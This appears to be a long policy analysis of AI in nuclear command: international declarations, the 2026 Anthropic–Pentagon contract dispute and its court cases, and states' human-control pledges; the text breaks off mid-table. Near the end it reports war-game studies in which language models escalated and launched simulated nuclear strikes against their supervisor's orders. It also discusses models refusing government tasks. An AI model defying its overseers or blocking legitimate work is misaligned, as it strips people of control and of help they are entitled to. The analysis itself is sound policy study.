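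In late July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI research. Clarke (2026) calls the request vague in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. It also concerns the speed of research rather than the use of AI in nuclear forces. But it shows that many developers would accept some restraint if it came from outside the industry and applied to their competitors too.

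The Manhattan Project comparison raises a problem for Meier's remedy. In 1946 Oppenheimer helped to draft a plan under which an international authority would own the most dangerous nuclear facilities. The United States put a revised version to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected it. The scientists had spoken up, as Meier wishes Olah had, but the governments still failed to agree. The physicists were also in a weaker position than today's developers, because they worked for a government that owned the bomb, whereas an AI company owns its model and can refuse to sell it.

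### Kimball's case against changeable policies

Olah's point about incentives also applies to governments. A nuclear-armed state competes with its rivals much as an AI laboratory does, and its officials are just as ambitious. Kimball told the Nobel laureates' assembly near Rome in July 2026 that "changeable national policies and executive orders are inadequate". He called for national legislation, effective regulation and new international agreements.

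Kimball's best example of a change is a US-led declaration on the military use of AI, launched in 2023. A draft committed governments to human control over all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use. The published version omits this commitment, and diplomatic efforts to promote the declaration have stalled under the second Trump administration. However, the same administration kept a promise made under the previous president when it told the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that it would keep a human in the loop in all cases.

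Treaties are not permanent either. New START expired, and the United States left the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. But leaving that treaty required six months' notice, which gave other governments time to protest, bargain or prepare. A president can replace an executive order in an afternoon, and if the order is secret, a rival may never find out. This difference is a better argument for binding rules than the claim that policies have already changed.

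Kimball's proposals are more specific than most in this debate. Nuclear-armed states would commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and would build in automatic barriers against any step towards nuclear use that no person had approved. AI that assists early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority. AI would not select targets for nuclear war plans or devise new strikes during a war (adaptive targeting). Each state would regularly report its safeguards and the AI tools in its nuclear command to a standing group of governmental experts, which could consider further limits. In September, Kimball (2026) added a call for independent audits in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*. He said a binding agreement would be ideal, but coordinated commitments would do as a start.

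Physical separation is the clearest of these rules, because an engineer with access can check whether a connection exists. It would stop a software error from launching a weapon directly, but it would not stop people from believing a false warning. Kimball's accompanying call to abandon prompt retaliation matters more for that risk. The targeting ban is harder to define because computers have long helped planners match warheads to targets, and negotiators would have to decide at what point a computer's calculations count as selecting a target.

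Kimball does not discuss the risk that the automatic barriers could block a proper order. That would violate the "always" half of the always/never requirement, and military commanders would surely object. Reporting is a much smaller burden on states. A government could leave things out of its report, but other governments would have something definite to question. If it filed a false report, it could also be caught in a lie, a risk it avoids by saying nothing.

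### From Chicago to Rome

The Rome Declaration came out of the meeting at which Kimball spoke. More than 200 people attended, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The declaration's full text, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty "prohibiting the reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems, and says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. It also calls on nuclear-armed states to conduct fail-safe reviews, lower alert levels, allow more time for decisions, move away from launching on warning, and negotiate the elimination of their weapons within an agreed period.

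According to the declaration, developers should publish the principles that guide their models' behaviour and be liable if the models depart from them. No organisation should start, and no government should permit, a fully automated process in which AI improves itself unless people can monitor and halt it. The declaration also calls for governments, companies and international organisations to work together to make a coordinated slowdown of advanced AI possible, through shared verification and testing.

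None of the declaration's duties for developers deals with nuclear weapons, apart from a general appeal for restraint in the most destabilising uses of AI. They do not include refusing nuclear work or telling a military customer about a model's known weaknesses. The liability clause would make a company liable only for breaking principles that it writes and publishes itself. A company could therefore reduce its liability by promising very little, while a more conscientious competitor would carry more legal risk. The declaration also says that developers should respect international law and human rights, but it does not tie liability to either. Lawmakers who adopted the liability clause would need to set a minimum for what the published principles contain.

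The declaration adopted in Chicago a year earlier gave companies no duties. Thirteen Nobel laureates and forty nuclear experts issued it, according to the University of Chicago, and addressed it to world leaders. AI was one item in a long list. The Nobel Laureate Assembly (2025) asked all states for more dialogue about the technology, and asked nuclear-armed states for stronger human control and more time to judge whether information was reliable. It proposed no treaty on AI but did ask for a "two-person rule", which would require at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

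Gryazin, writing for the European Leadership Network, considers the Chicago text more specific than the Rome text on human control and decision time. The Chicago text does include a two-person rule, which the Rome text leaves out. This rule would change the American system, where the president alone can order a strike. But the Rome text is more specific on decision time, since it names alert levels and launch on warning. A second person would provide some protection against a mistaken AI assessment, though less than it seems if both people rely on the same assessment.

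### Who binds the states

A government can impose a law on a company that objects, but a treaty binds a nuclear-armed state only if that state consents. When the UN General Assembly voted in December 2025 on the risks of AI in nuclear command, all nine nuclear-armed states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore. If these states are the problem, a rule that requires their consent looks like a poor solution.

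Supporters of binding rules reply that rivals can agree to binding limits. The United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear forces by treaty for decades because each wanted the other's forces limited. Kimball urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to use a summit planned for September to open talks on rules for AI in nuclear systems. Legislatures can also bind their own governments. The US Congress can refuse to fund a system, and both Meier and Kimball favour legislation. But this works only where the legislature can defy the executive, and the legislatures of China, Russia and North Korea cannot.

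Other states can apply pressure. In September 2025, Dutch prime minister Dick Schoof urged UN members to sign a binding agreement keeping nuclear use under human control (WORLD, *Netherlands asks UN members to ban AI-controlled nukes*, 2025). RSIS finds some encouragement in the December vote, in which four of the five recognised nuclear powers opposed a non-binding resolution. Their opposition suggests they thought it might still create expectations. That may be right, but no nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty that bans nuclear weapons, despite years of similar pressure.

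A more serious difficulty is that states will most readily sign rules against actions they do not want to take. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand a launch decision to a machine, and that the real dangers include arms racing and human miscalculation. If that is right, a treaty protecting human control over launch might be fairly easy to reach but would prevent very little.

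However, there is some evidence that automation could tempt a government. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, who warned against automated nuclear threats in War on the Rocks in August 2026, presented more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public with an imagined crisis in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. In one version people control the Russian decision, and in the other an automated system will respond once it detects intervention. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, members of the public were over 13 per cent more likely to believe that Russia would use nuclear weapons when the threat was automated, and the MPs were about 9 per cent more likely to favour withdrawing from Estonia's defence.

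Most participants did not change their position, and the figure for MPs is fragile, because it amounts to about five people if half of them saw each version and the 9 per cent means percentage points. The experiment also does not show that any leader would accept the danger of building such a system. Still, it points to a reason to want one, or to pretend to have one. A state that gives up automated threats may lose a little power to coerce, so it will want its rivals to give them up too, which is the usual reason for a treaty. Horowitz himself has said that a binding instrument on human control of nuclear weapons is needed, according to HCSS, a Dutch research institute. Such an instrument could not prevent a leader from bluffing about an automated system, but a leader who claimed to have one would be admitting to breaking the treaty.

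### What "reckless" would forbid

The Rome Declaration does not define "reckless". In criminal law the word usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so proving recklessness requires evidence of what someone knew. Every government will describe its own use of AI as careful and will classify the evidence to the contrary. The declaration's stated purpose, to maintain "meaningful human control", does not clarify the term either. Kimball, who also uses the phrase "reckless integration", concedes that governments have no agreed definitions for keeping a human in the loop.

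The word does have one merit, which is to imply that some integration is acceptable, such as software that notices a failing sensor.

UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, reports that the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain wants a narrower rule, a legally binding instrument to keep "the decision to authorize the use of nuclear weapons" under human control. Negotiators could define such a rule much more easily. But it would allow a state to install a model that chooses nuclear targets and presents them to its leader for approval, because a person would still authorise the strike. Kimball would ban such a model. Under the Rome wording, its legality would depend on whether the state had been reckless, which the state would deny.

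Supporters are still working on the details. Kimball's association, the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and Meier's think tank are preparing a list of specific options for limiting AI in nuclear operations, as part of the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* project. A treaty could use such a list in much the same way as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans toxic chemicals in general terms, except for permitted purposes, and separately lists particular chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. A treaty on nuclear command could likewise forbid any use of AI that removes human control, and attach a list of prohibited connections and functions that states could extend as the technology changes.

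The obvious first prohibition is on connecting warning software to launch authority. Even this could be difficult for Russia, because the Soviet Perimeter system was designed to use old-fashioned automation to pass launch authority to a junior officer under certain conditions after an attack. Negotiators would first have to decide whether that automation counts as artificial intelligence, and then whether it was reckless.

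## Who sets the limits on military use, the government or the company

Without a treaty, the limits on what an AI model may do for the American military come from US law, Pentagon policy and the contract with the company that built the model. In 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disputed contract terms with the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department). The two sides argued over a hypothetical nuclear missile attack, although the contract was not about nuclear command. When the talks failed, the agency that produces American warheads halted work that used Claude.

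### Two claims to authority

One argument for letting the government set these limits is accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. In April Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company" (CGTN, 2026). Whether or not Anthropic's limits are wise, letting one supplier overrule a lawful decision would let others do the same, and their owners may have worse judgement or a financial interest in the outcome. A military that bought models from four developers could have to follow four sets of company rules as well as the law.

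The argument for letting the government set the limits is strongest where a system has to work immediately. A commander who relies on a model to help detect or stop an attack needs to know that it will not refuse, which is the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has a related complaint about the values Anthropic trains into Claude. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic's 'Soul' Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes him objecting to a company's "policy preference that is baked into the model".

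A developer's claim to set limits rests on what it knows. It trains and tests its model, so it may know of failures that the buyer has not found. If it expects the model to fail at a task where failure kills people, it should refuse to supply the model for that task. Similarly, a parachute maker should not sell the army a batch it knows is faulty, even though the army has a legal right to jump. On this view a refusal is not a veto, because the customer can use another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that a government dissatisfied with the model could decline to buy it.

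This argument supports only one of Anthropic's two limits well. The company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to autonomous warfare mainly because Claude could not do it reliably. The Pentagon could check that claim by testing the model, and the duty to refuse would lapse if the model became good enough. The objection to surveillance was mostly about democracy. Fortune (2026) reports Amodei's argument that AI can combine public data that is harmless in isolation, such as location records and browsing history, into a full picture of any citizen's life. That may well be a good reason for a law. But a developer has no special expertise in how a democracy should balance privacy against security, so Anthropic's refusal here is a matter of conscience, and any seller is free to refuse on that basis.

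### What each side demanded

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always prohibited the two disputed uses. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives an example of the disputed military use, a system in which Claude, on its own, identifies a target, determines that the criteria for an attack are met and launches the strike.

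In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary, ordered officials to put such a clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. Amodei wrote to Michael that these two came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

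Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the whole government. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats conflict, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the government to use, while the second implies that the government needs it.

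Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, but conceded in his statement that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The two sides agreed on more than their language suggested. Thayer, on the government's side, accepts that a company may walk away, and Amodei accepted that the Pentagon may replace it. They disagreed about whether a supplier that stays may attach conditions. The penalties also raised the question of what a government may do to a supplier that will not drop its conditions.

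Neither of Anthropic's limits mentions nuclear weapons. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare would presumably stop Claude from launching a nuclear strike by itself, which US policy already rules out. It would not stop the Pentagon from using Claude to merge warning data, rank a president's options or propose nuclear targets, because a person would still make the decision. Anthropic's terms and the Pentagon's would therefore have had much the same effect on the uses that most worry Kimball.

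"All lawful uses" is also a weak limit on AI in nuclear command, because the 2024 statute on the subject is very vague. Anthropic argued that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible. Nuclear command law has the same problem, and Anthropic could have made the argument about it with more authority, since whether a model can interpret conflicting radar readings is a question about the model's reliability.

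### The missile question

Michael tested Anthropic's terms with a hypothetical attack on the United States, and the Pentagon and Anthropic still dispute what the company answered. In a Washington Post story reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a defence official said the Pentagon asked whether it could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming intercontinental ballistic missile. The official described Amodei's reply as an invitation to call the company. The story dates this meeting to January. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a similar exchange about hypersonic missiles in early December 2025.

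In Pirate Wires, Michael says he described a missile barrage that left 90 seconds to act. He says Anthropic was willing to make an exception but wanted him to call each time he needed one, and that 20 people in the room could confirm this. In a court declaration, he dated the meeting to 4 December and said the Pentagon would have had to call "in real time". According to *Anthropic offered Pentagon the ability to use AI systems for missile defense*, an Anthropic spokesperson said it was "patently false" that the Pentagon would have to call Anthropic for each missile defence operation.

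The accounts are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests. Anthropic may have offered to consider exceptions on request, intending those requests to come during the negotiations or before an operation, and Michael may have understood this as an offer to take calls during an attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policy.

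If Michael is right, the arrangement was absurd, because nobody can negotiate an exception in 90 seconds. But the usage policy was only a contract term and could not have stopped a missile defence crew. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the Pentagon used the model, so a crew would have fired and any legal dispute would have come afterwards. A refusal trained into the model is a more serious danger, because the crew might discover it during the attack. An "all lawful uses" clause does not remove such a refusal, so the Pentagon has to find it by testing the model beforehand.

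Missile defence is also a misleading test of whether AI needs limits in nuclear operations. If a defence system mistakes debris for a warhead and fires at it, the military loses an interceptor and may alarm a rival. If the system fails to fire at a real warhead, a city may be destroyed. The greater danger in missile defence is therefore acting too slowly, whereas in retaliation it is acting on a false alarm, which could start a nuclear war. SecurityWeek reports that Michael has argued the United States needs AI for Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, because a human operator might not be able to tell objects apart in a 90-second attack. That is a good reason to exempt missile defence from a ban on autonomous weapons, but a poor reason to have no ban at all.

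### The penalties

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for those that depended on it. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. In early March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. According to CGTN, no American company had publicly received such a designation before.

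The orders reached the nuclear agencies within days, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The NNSA, which produces the warheads, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and issued stop-work orders to the company. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civil nuclear power, refused a request to authorise a Claude model. Anthropic told the court that if the penalties stood, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It estimated the total loss for 2026 at several billion dollars.

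Other evidence is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a contract. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the disputed restrictions were in place.

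### Two courts and two statutes

According to its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic had to challenge the two designations in different courts because they rest on different laws. Section 3252 of the military code concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 concerns the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt or deny its use.

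In California on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the company did not meet the definition in section 3252, that the government had denied it a fair chance to respond, and that the penalties were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

A month later, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted Anthropic's training of restrictions into Claude as "manipulating" the product, whatever the motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". But according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply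 Chain Risk Designation*, they thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a "critical defense system" would "fail to engage", because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce contract limits through training. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

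The dissent is more convincing. Nearly every commercial developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading the Pentagon could designate almost any of them a supply chain risk. The majority had some evidence that refusals matter in practice, since D.C. Circuit judges noted that Claude had declined tasks for government users more than once. But in the incident the government cited repeatedly in the California case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version after delivery, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes.

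The courts also disagreed about the Pentagon's motive. The majority in Washington found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. It reasoned that the company had called for restrictions since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million and acted only when negotiations failed, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Judge Lin relied on Michael's memo of 2 March, which says the risk increased partly because Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". An official's written reasons are better evidence of motive than the order of events. But the first reason the memo lists is the company's insistence on its terms, so the motive was probably mixed.

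Both rulings stand for now. Judge Lin's permanent injunction blocks the designation under section 3252, but the FASCSA designation remains in force, and The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises defence contractors to keep complying with it. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but civilian agencies may still buy it. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, and the court had not decided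 by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018.

### What the other developers accepted

By mid-February, Anthropic's competitors OpenAI, Google and xAI had all agreed to lift the safeguards that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified Pentagon work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon wanted all three to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes" in both classified and unclassified work. An official claimed that one company, which Axios did not identify, had agreed and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

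OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic. The deal allegedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "safety theater" in an internal memo. His opinion is weak evidence of what the layer does, because OpenAI had just won the business Anthropic lost. But if OpenAI kept some safeguard of its own, the Pentagon was willing to accept conditions from a supplier, and the two companies' positions differed less than the Pentagon's treatment of them suggests.

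None of the terms described in these reports mentions nuclear weapons. A clause covering all lawful purposes would allow nuclear work unless another law forbade it. The only restriction on nuclear weapons in the court record is that Anthropic trained Claude not to help make them. Few people would object to this safeguard against misuse, but it is awkward for the NNSA, whose lawful job is making nuclear weapons. The obvious solution is a special version for cleared users, much as Anthropic already offered the military a less restricted model than it sold to the public.

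### The weapons laboratories

The United States has relied on private organisations to develop nuclear weapons before. The government owns the three laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, and hires contractors to run them. The University of California ran Los Alamos from its founding in 1943, and the telephone company AT&T ran Sandia from 1949 to 1993 without taking a profit. The contractors employ the scientists and manage the work, while the government decides what to build, pays for it and owns the result.

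This arrangement supports the government's view of who sets the limits on military use. A laboratory contractor has no say over targets, alert levels or whether to use a weapon. It can leave, as AT&T did, but it cannot forbid particular uses while it remains the contractor.

However, the arrangement also protects the experts' right to report problems. Each year the three laboratory directors must state whether the weapons in their care are safe and reliable, and whether the country needs to resume nuclear testing to be sure. A director who has doubts cannot keep a warhead out of service, but the secretaries of energy and defence must by law pass the assessments to the president unchanged.

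AI developers could have a similar duty. A contract could leave every decision about military use to the Pentagon but require the developer to report regularly on which tasks its model performs badly, and require officials to pass the reports on unaltered. The developer's claim to a right of refusal depends on knowing these weaknesses, and the reports would give the government the same knowledge. The treatment of Anthropic makes such candour less likely. The company lost its contract for refusing a term, but Michael also held its public statements against it in his memo, and other developers may fear that a frank warning about their own model would be treated as hostility.

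Like the comparison with the Manhattan Project, this one fails because the government does not own Claude. Anthropic trains Claude with private money and sells it mainly to civilians, so the company has a reputation to protect and a legitimate interest in what its product does. The government could avoid dealing with that interest by paying for its own models, as it does for warheads. But then nobody outside government could refuse its requests, so it would need something like the directors' assessments even more.

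### What developers owe beyond the contract

In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) argue that AI researchers must take a leading role in arms control research, a duty that does not depend on any contract. They say arms control has reduced catastrophic risks in the past, but its diplomacy and methods of checking compliance are not ready for military AI, which creates problems that nobody has yet fully defined. Both work at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which is also run by a contractor but does not design warheads.

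Fujimoto and Benz's best example is a detector used in inspections under a 1987 treaty. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off. No instrument can yet do the equivalent for a dangerous AI model, and diplomats are unlikely to invent one. The example supports having scientists make a limit measurable and governments decide what the limit is. Fujimoto and Benz ask researchers to lead the research rather than the negotiations, so their argument doesn't support letting a company set the limits itself.

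Some experiments have produced evidence that could justify a developer's refusal to supply a model. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of imaginary nations, with options ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found that some of twelve newer models launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not prevent this. These models are now several generations old, and a role-playing exercise is very different from real military command. But a developer that saw such results in a current model would have a duty at least to tell a military customer, and probably to refuse to supply the model for advising on nuclear options.

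A company that acts alone on such results may lose the work to a competitor. In *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025) recommend "responsible innovation", in which developers look for harms their work might cause, including those they would not usually consider, and act to reduce them. They say large companies should disclose how they assess risks and make it safer for outsiders to test their models, academics should teach these habits, and governments should pay for independent testing. After consulting more than 200 experts, they concluded that self-governance would not be enough. They call AI risk management a collective action problem and want governments to impose minimum standards on everyone.

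This describes the events of February quite well. Anthropic refused a contract term, its competitors were more flexible, and the Pentagon could turn to them instead. But SIPRI's remedy depends on a government that wants to raise standards, and in this dispute the government demanded that developers lower them. International coordination might help, though foreign governments can do little about a Pentagon contract.

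The SIPRI report defines misuse as using a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. By that definition, using Claude for autonomous warfare would be misuse even if it were legal. The majority in Washington came close to the opposite position, that the creators threaten security by trying to prevent the use. SIPRI's definition works well for misuse by criminals and propagandists, the cases it is mainly meant to cover. But it is a poor guide to lawful military use, because it would make a company's preferences the test of whether a government had done wrong.

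### Who has the leverage

Anthropic had leverage because the Pentagon had come to need it. Claude was the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that defence leaders were alarmed to realise how indispensable the company had become. The six-month phase-out confirms that they could not replace it immediately. While that dependence lasted, a refusal by Anthropic had some of the force of a veto, and the Pentagon's complaint on this point was fair. But the Pentagon could fix this by using several suppliers, and it was already negotiating with three others. Each new supplier makes any one company's refusal less dangerous to national defence, which weakens the case for punishing a company that refuses.

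Developers would have more leverage if they refused together. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, but their employers did not adopt Anthropic's limits.

The government has many more ways to apply pressure than a company does. It can withhold contracts and security clearances, frighten off a company's other customers, and threaten to compel production. Courts are reluctant to intervene quickly. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. More than 100 of Anthropic's business customers had by then contacted the company, worried about the penalties.

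The government can also directly restrict a company's civilian business. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the government's combined powers over new models as licensing in practice, although the president's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. A developer that turns down a military contract can survive on its other customers, but not if the government stops it from selling to them.

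These powers are much better at keeping a model off the market than at making a company build what the government wants. Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply an unrestricted Claude, but excluded it instead. Compulsion would have been especially unsuitable for nuclear work. The engineers would have been unwilling, and they had said the model could not do the task reliably. The Pentagon would have had to trust the model anyway, and would still have needed the engineers' help to find out where it fails.

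## What nuclear-armed states promise about human control

Most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* quotes such statements from seven of the nine. Some cover only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaders are least likely to hand to a machine, while others also cover the warnings and advice that inform it.

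### The pledges word by word

The first and broadest promise came in August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that people would stay in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the radar crews, intelligence analysts and software that a leader relies on. Shanahan (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the three governments did not mention AI. If anything, this makes the promise more durable, since it applies to any technology that might replace a person. The word "critical" weakens the promise, because each government decides for itself which actions count.

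In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a narrower commitment to "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It included China but did not cover the steps that inform the decision or carry it out. Either government could let software detect an apparent attack, judge it to be real and draft the response without breaking this commitment, as long as a person made the final decision.

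Under section 1638 of the US defence act of 2024, it is US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". This protects human control over carrying out the president's orders, but does not cover the warnings that reach the president beforehand.

In its report to the 2026 review conference, the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for "informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The promise therefore again covers the warnings that inform those decisions. But it omits some of the wording of the Biden administration's 2022 nuclear policy, which promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing them. Read strictly, the 2022 policy requires a person at every critical step, while a single person somewhere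 in the process could satisfy the newer text, though the drafters may only have meant to shorten the sentence.

The phrase "human in the loop" is a poor fit for AI that informs decisions. The Pentagon's 2012 definition describes a weapon that cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised that target. This definition suits a missile about to fire, but it barely explains what a person must do while software summarises intelligence.

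Russia told the same conference that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" (machine translation), with strict oversight by its highest leaders. Strategic Simplicity's *Messages from Moscow* (2026), a commentary on the Russian report, quotes a slightly different English version and finds no earlier Russian statement of the kind. "The field of nuclear weapons" is broad enough to include early warning, but so vague that hardly any practice would clearly violate the statement. In December 2024 Russia had opposed putting phrases such as "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define them. That objection was reasonable, and it applies equally to "decisive role".

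In a November 2025 white paper, China added that humans must take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems must be under human control. Responsibility is easier to arrange than control, since a state can hold an officer responsible for a decision he could not check.

India's pledge narrowed during 2026. In February its foreign secretary said that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". On 19 October an Indian member of parliament, Manish Tewari, told a UN committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times (2026). The later statement covers only the decision to use the weapons, and it replaces "will" with "should". Tewari also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command and control raises "real questions".

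Pakistan supports the principle of human control and urges every nuclear-armed state to endorse it. It has endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the 2022 language about human control over actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. Pakistan has therefore gone further than India in its stated commitments.

The Arms Control Association lists no pledge on human control from Israel or North Korea. Israel can hardly explain how it would control weapons it has never confirmed having, but this doesn't apply to North Korea, which openly says it has nuclear weapons.

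The newest promise is the hardest to interpret. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said on television that they had reached an understanding about military AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this understanding. ("SI", short for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) Bessent first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes. He then said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

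Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in these remarks, though a nuclear strike is surely a major operation. More importantly, "involved" is much weaker than "in control", since an officer who switches on an automated system is involved in everything it does afterwards. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency gave a different version, in which Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control".

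The understanding's one advantage over the 2024 statement is that it covers conventional operations, where a nuclear crisis is more likely to begin. But *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how it would work. The record of the 2024 statement is discouraging. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), updated on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, reports that analysts could not tell whether either country had taken steps in line with it, although the two had agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents.

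| Pledge | Decision to use | Informing it | Executing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, August 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
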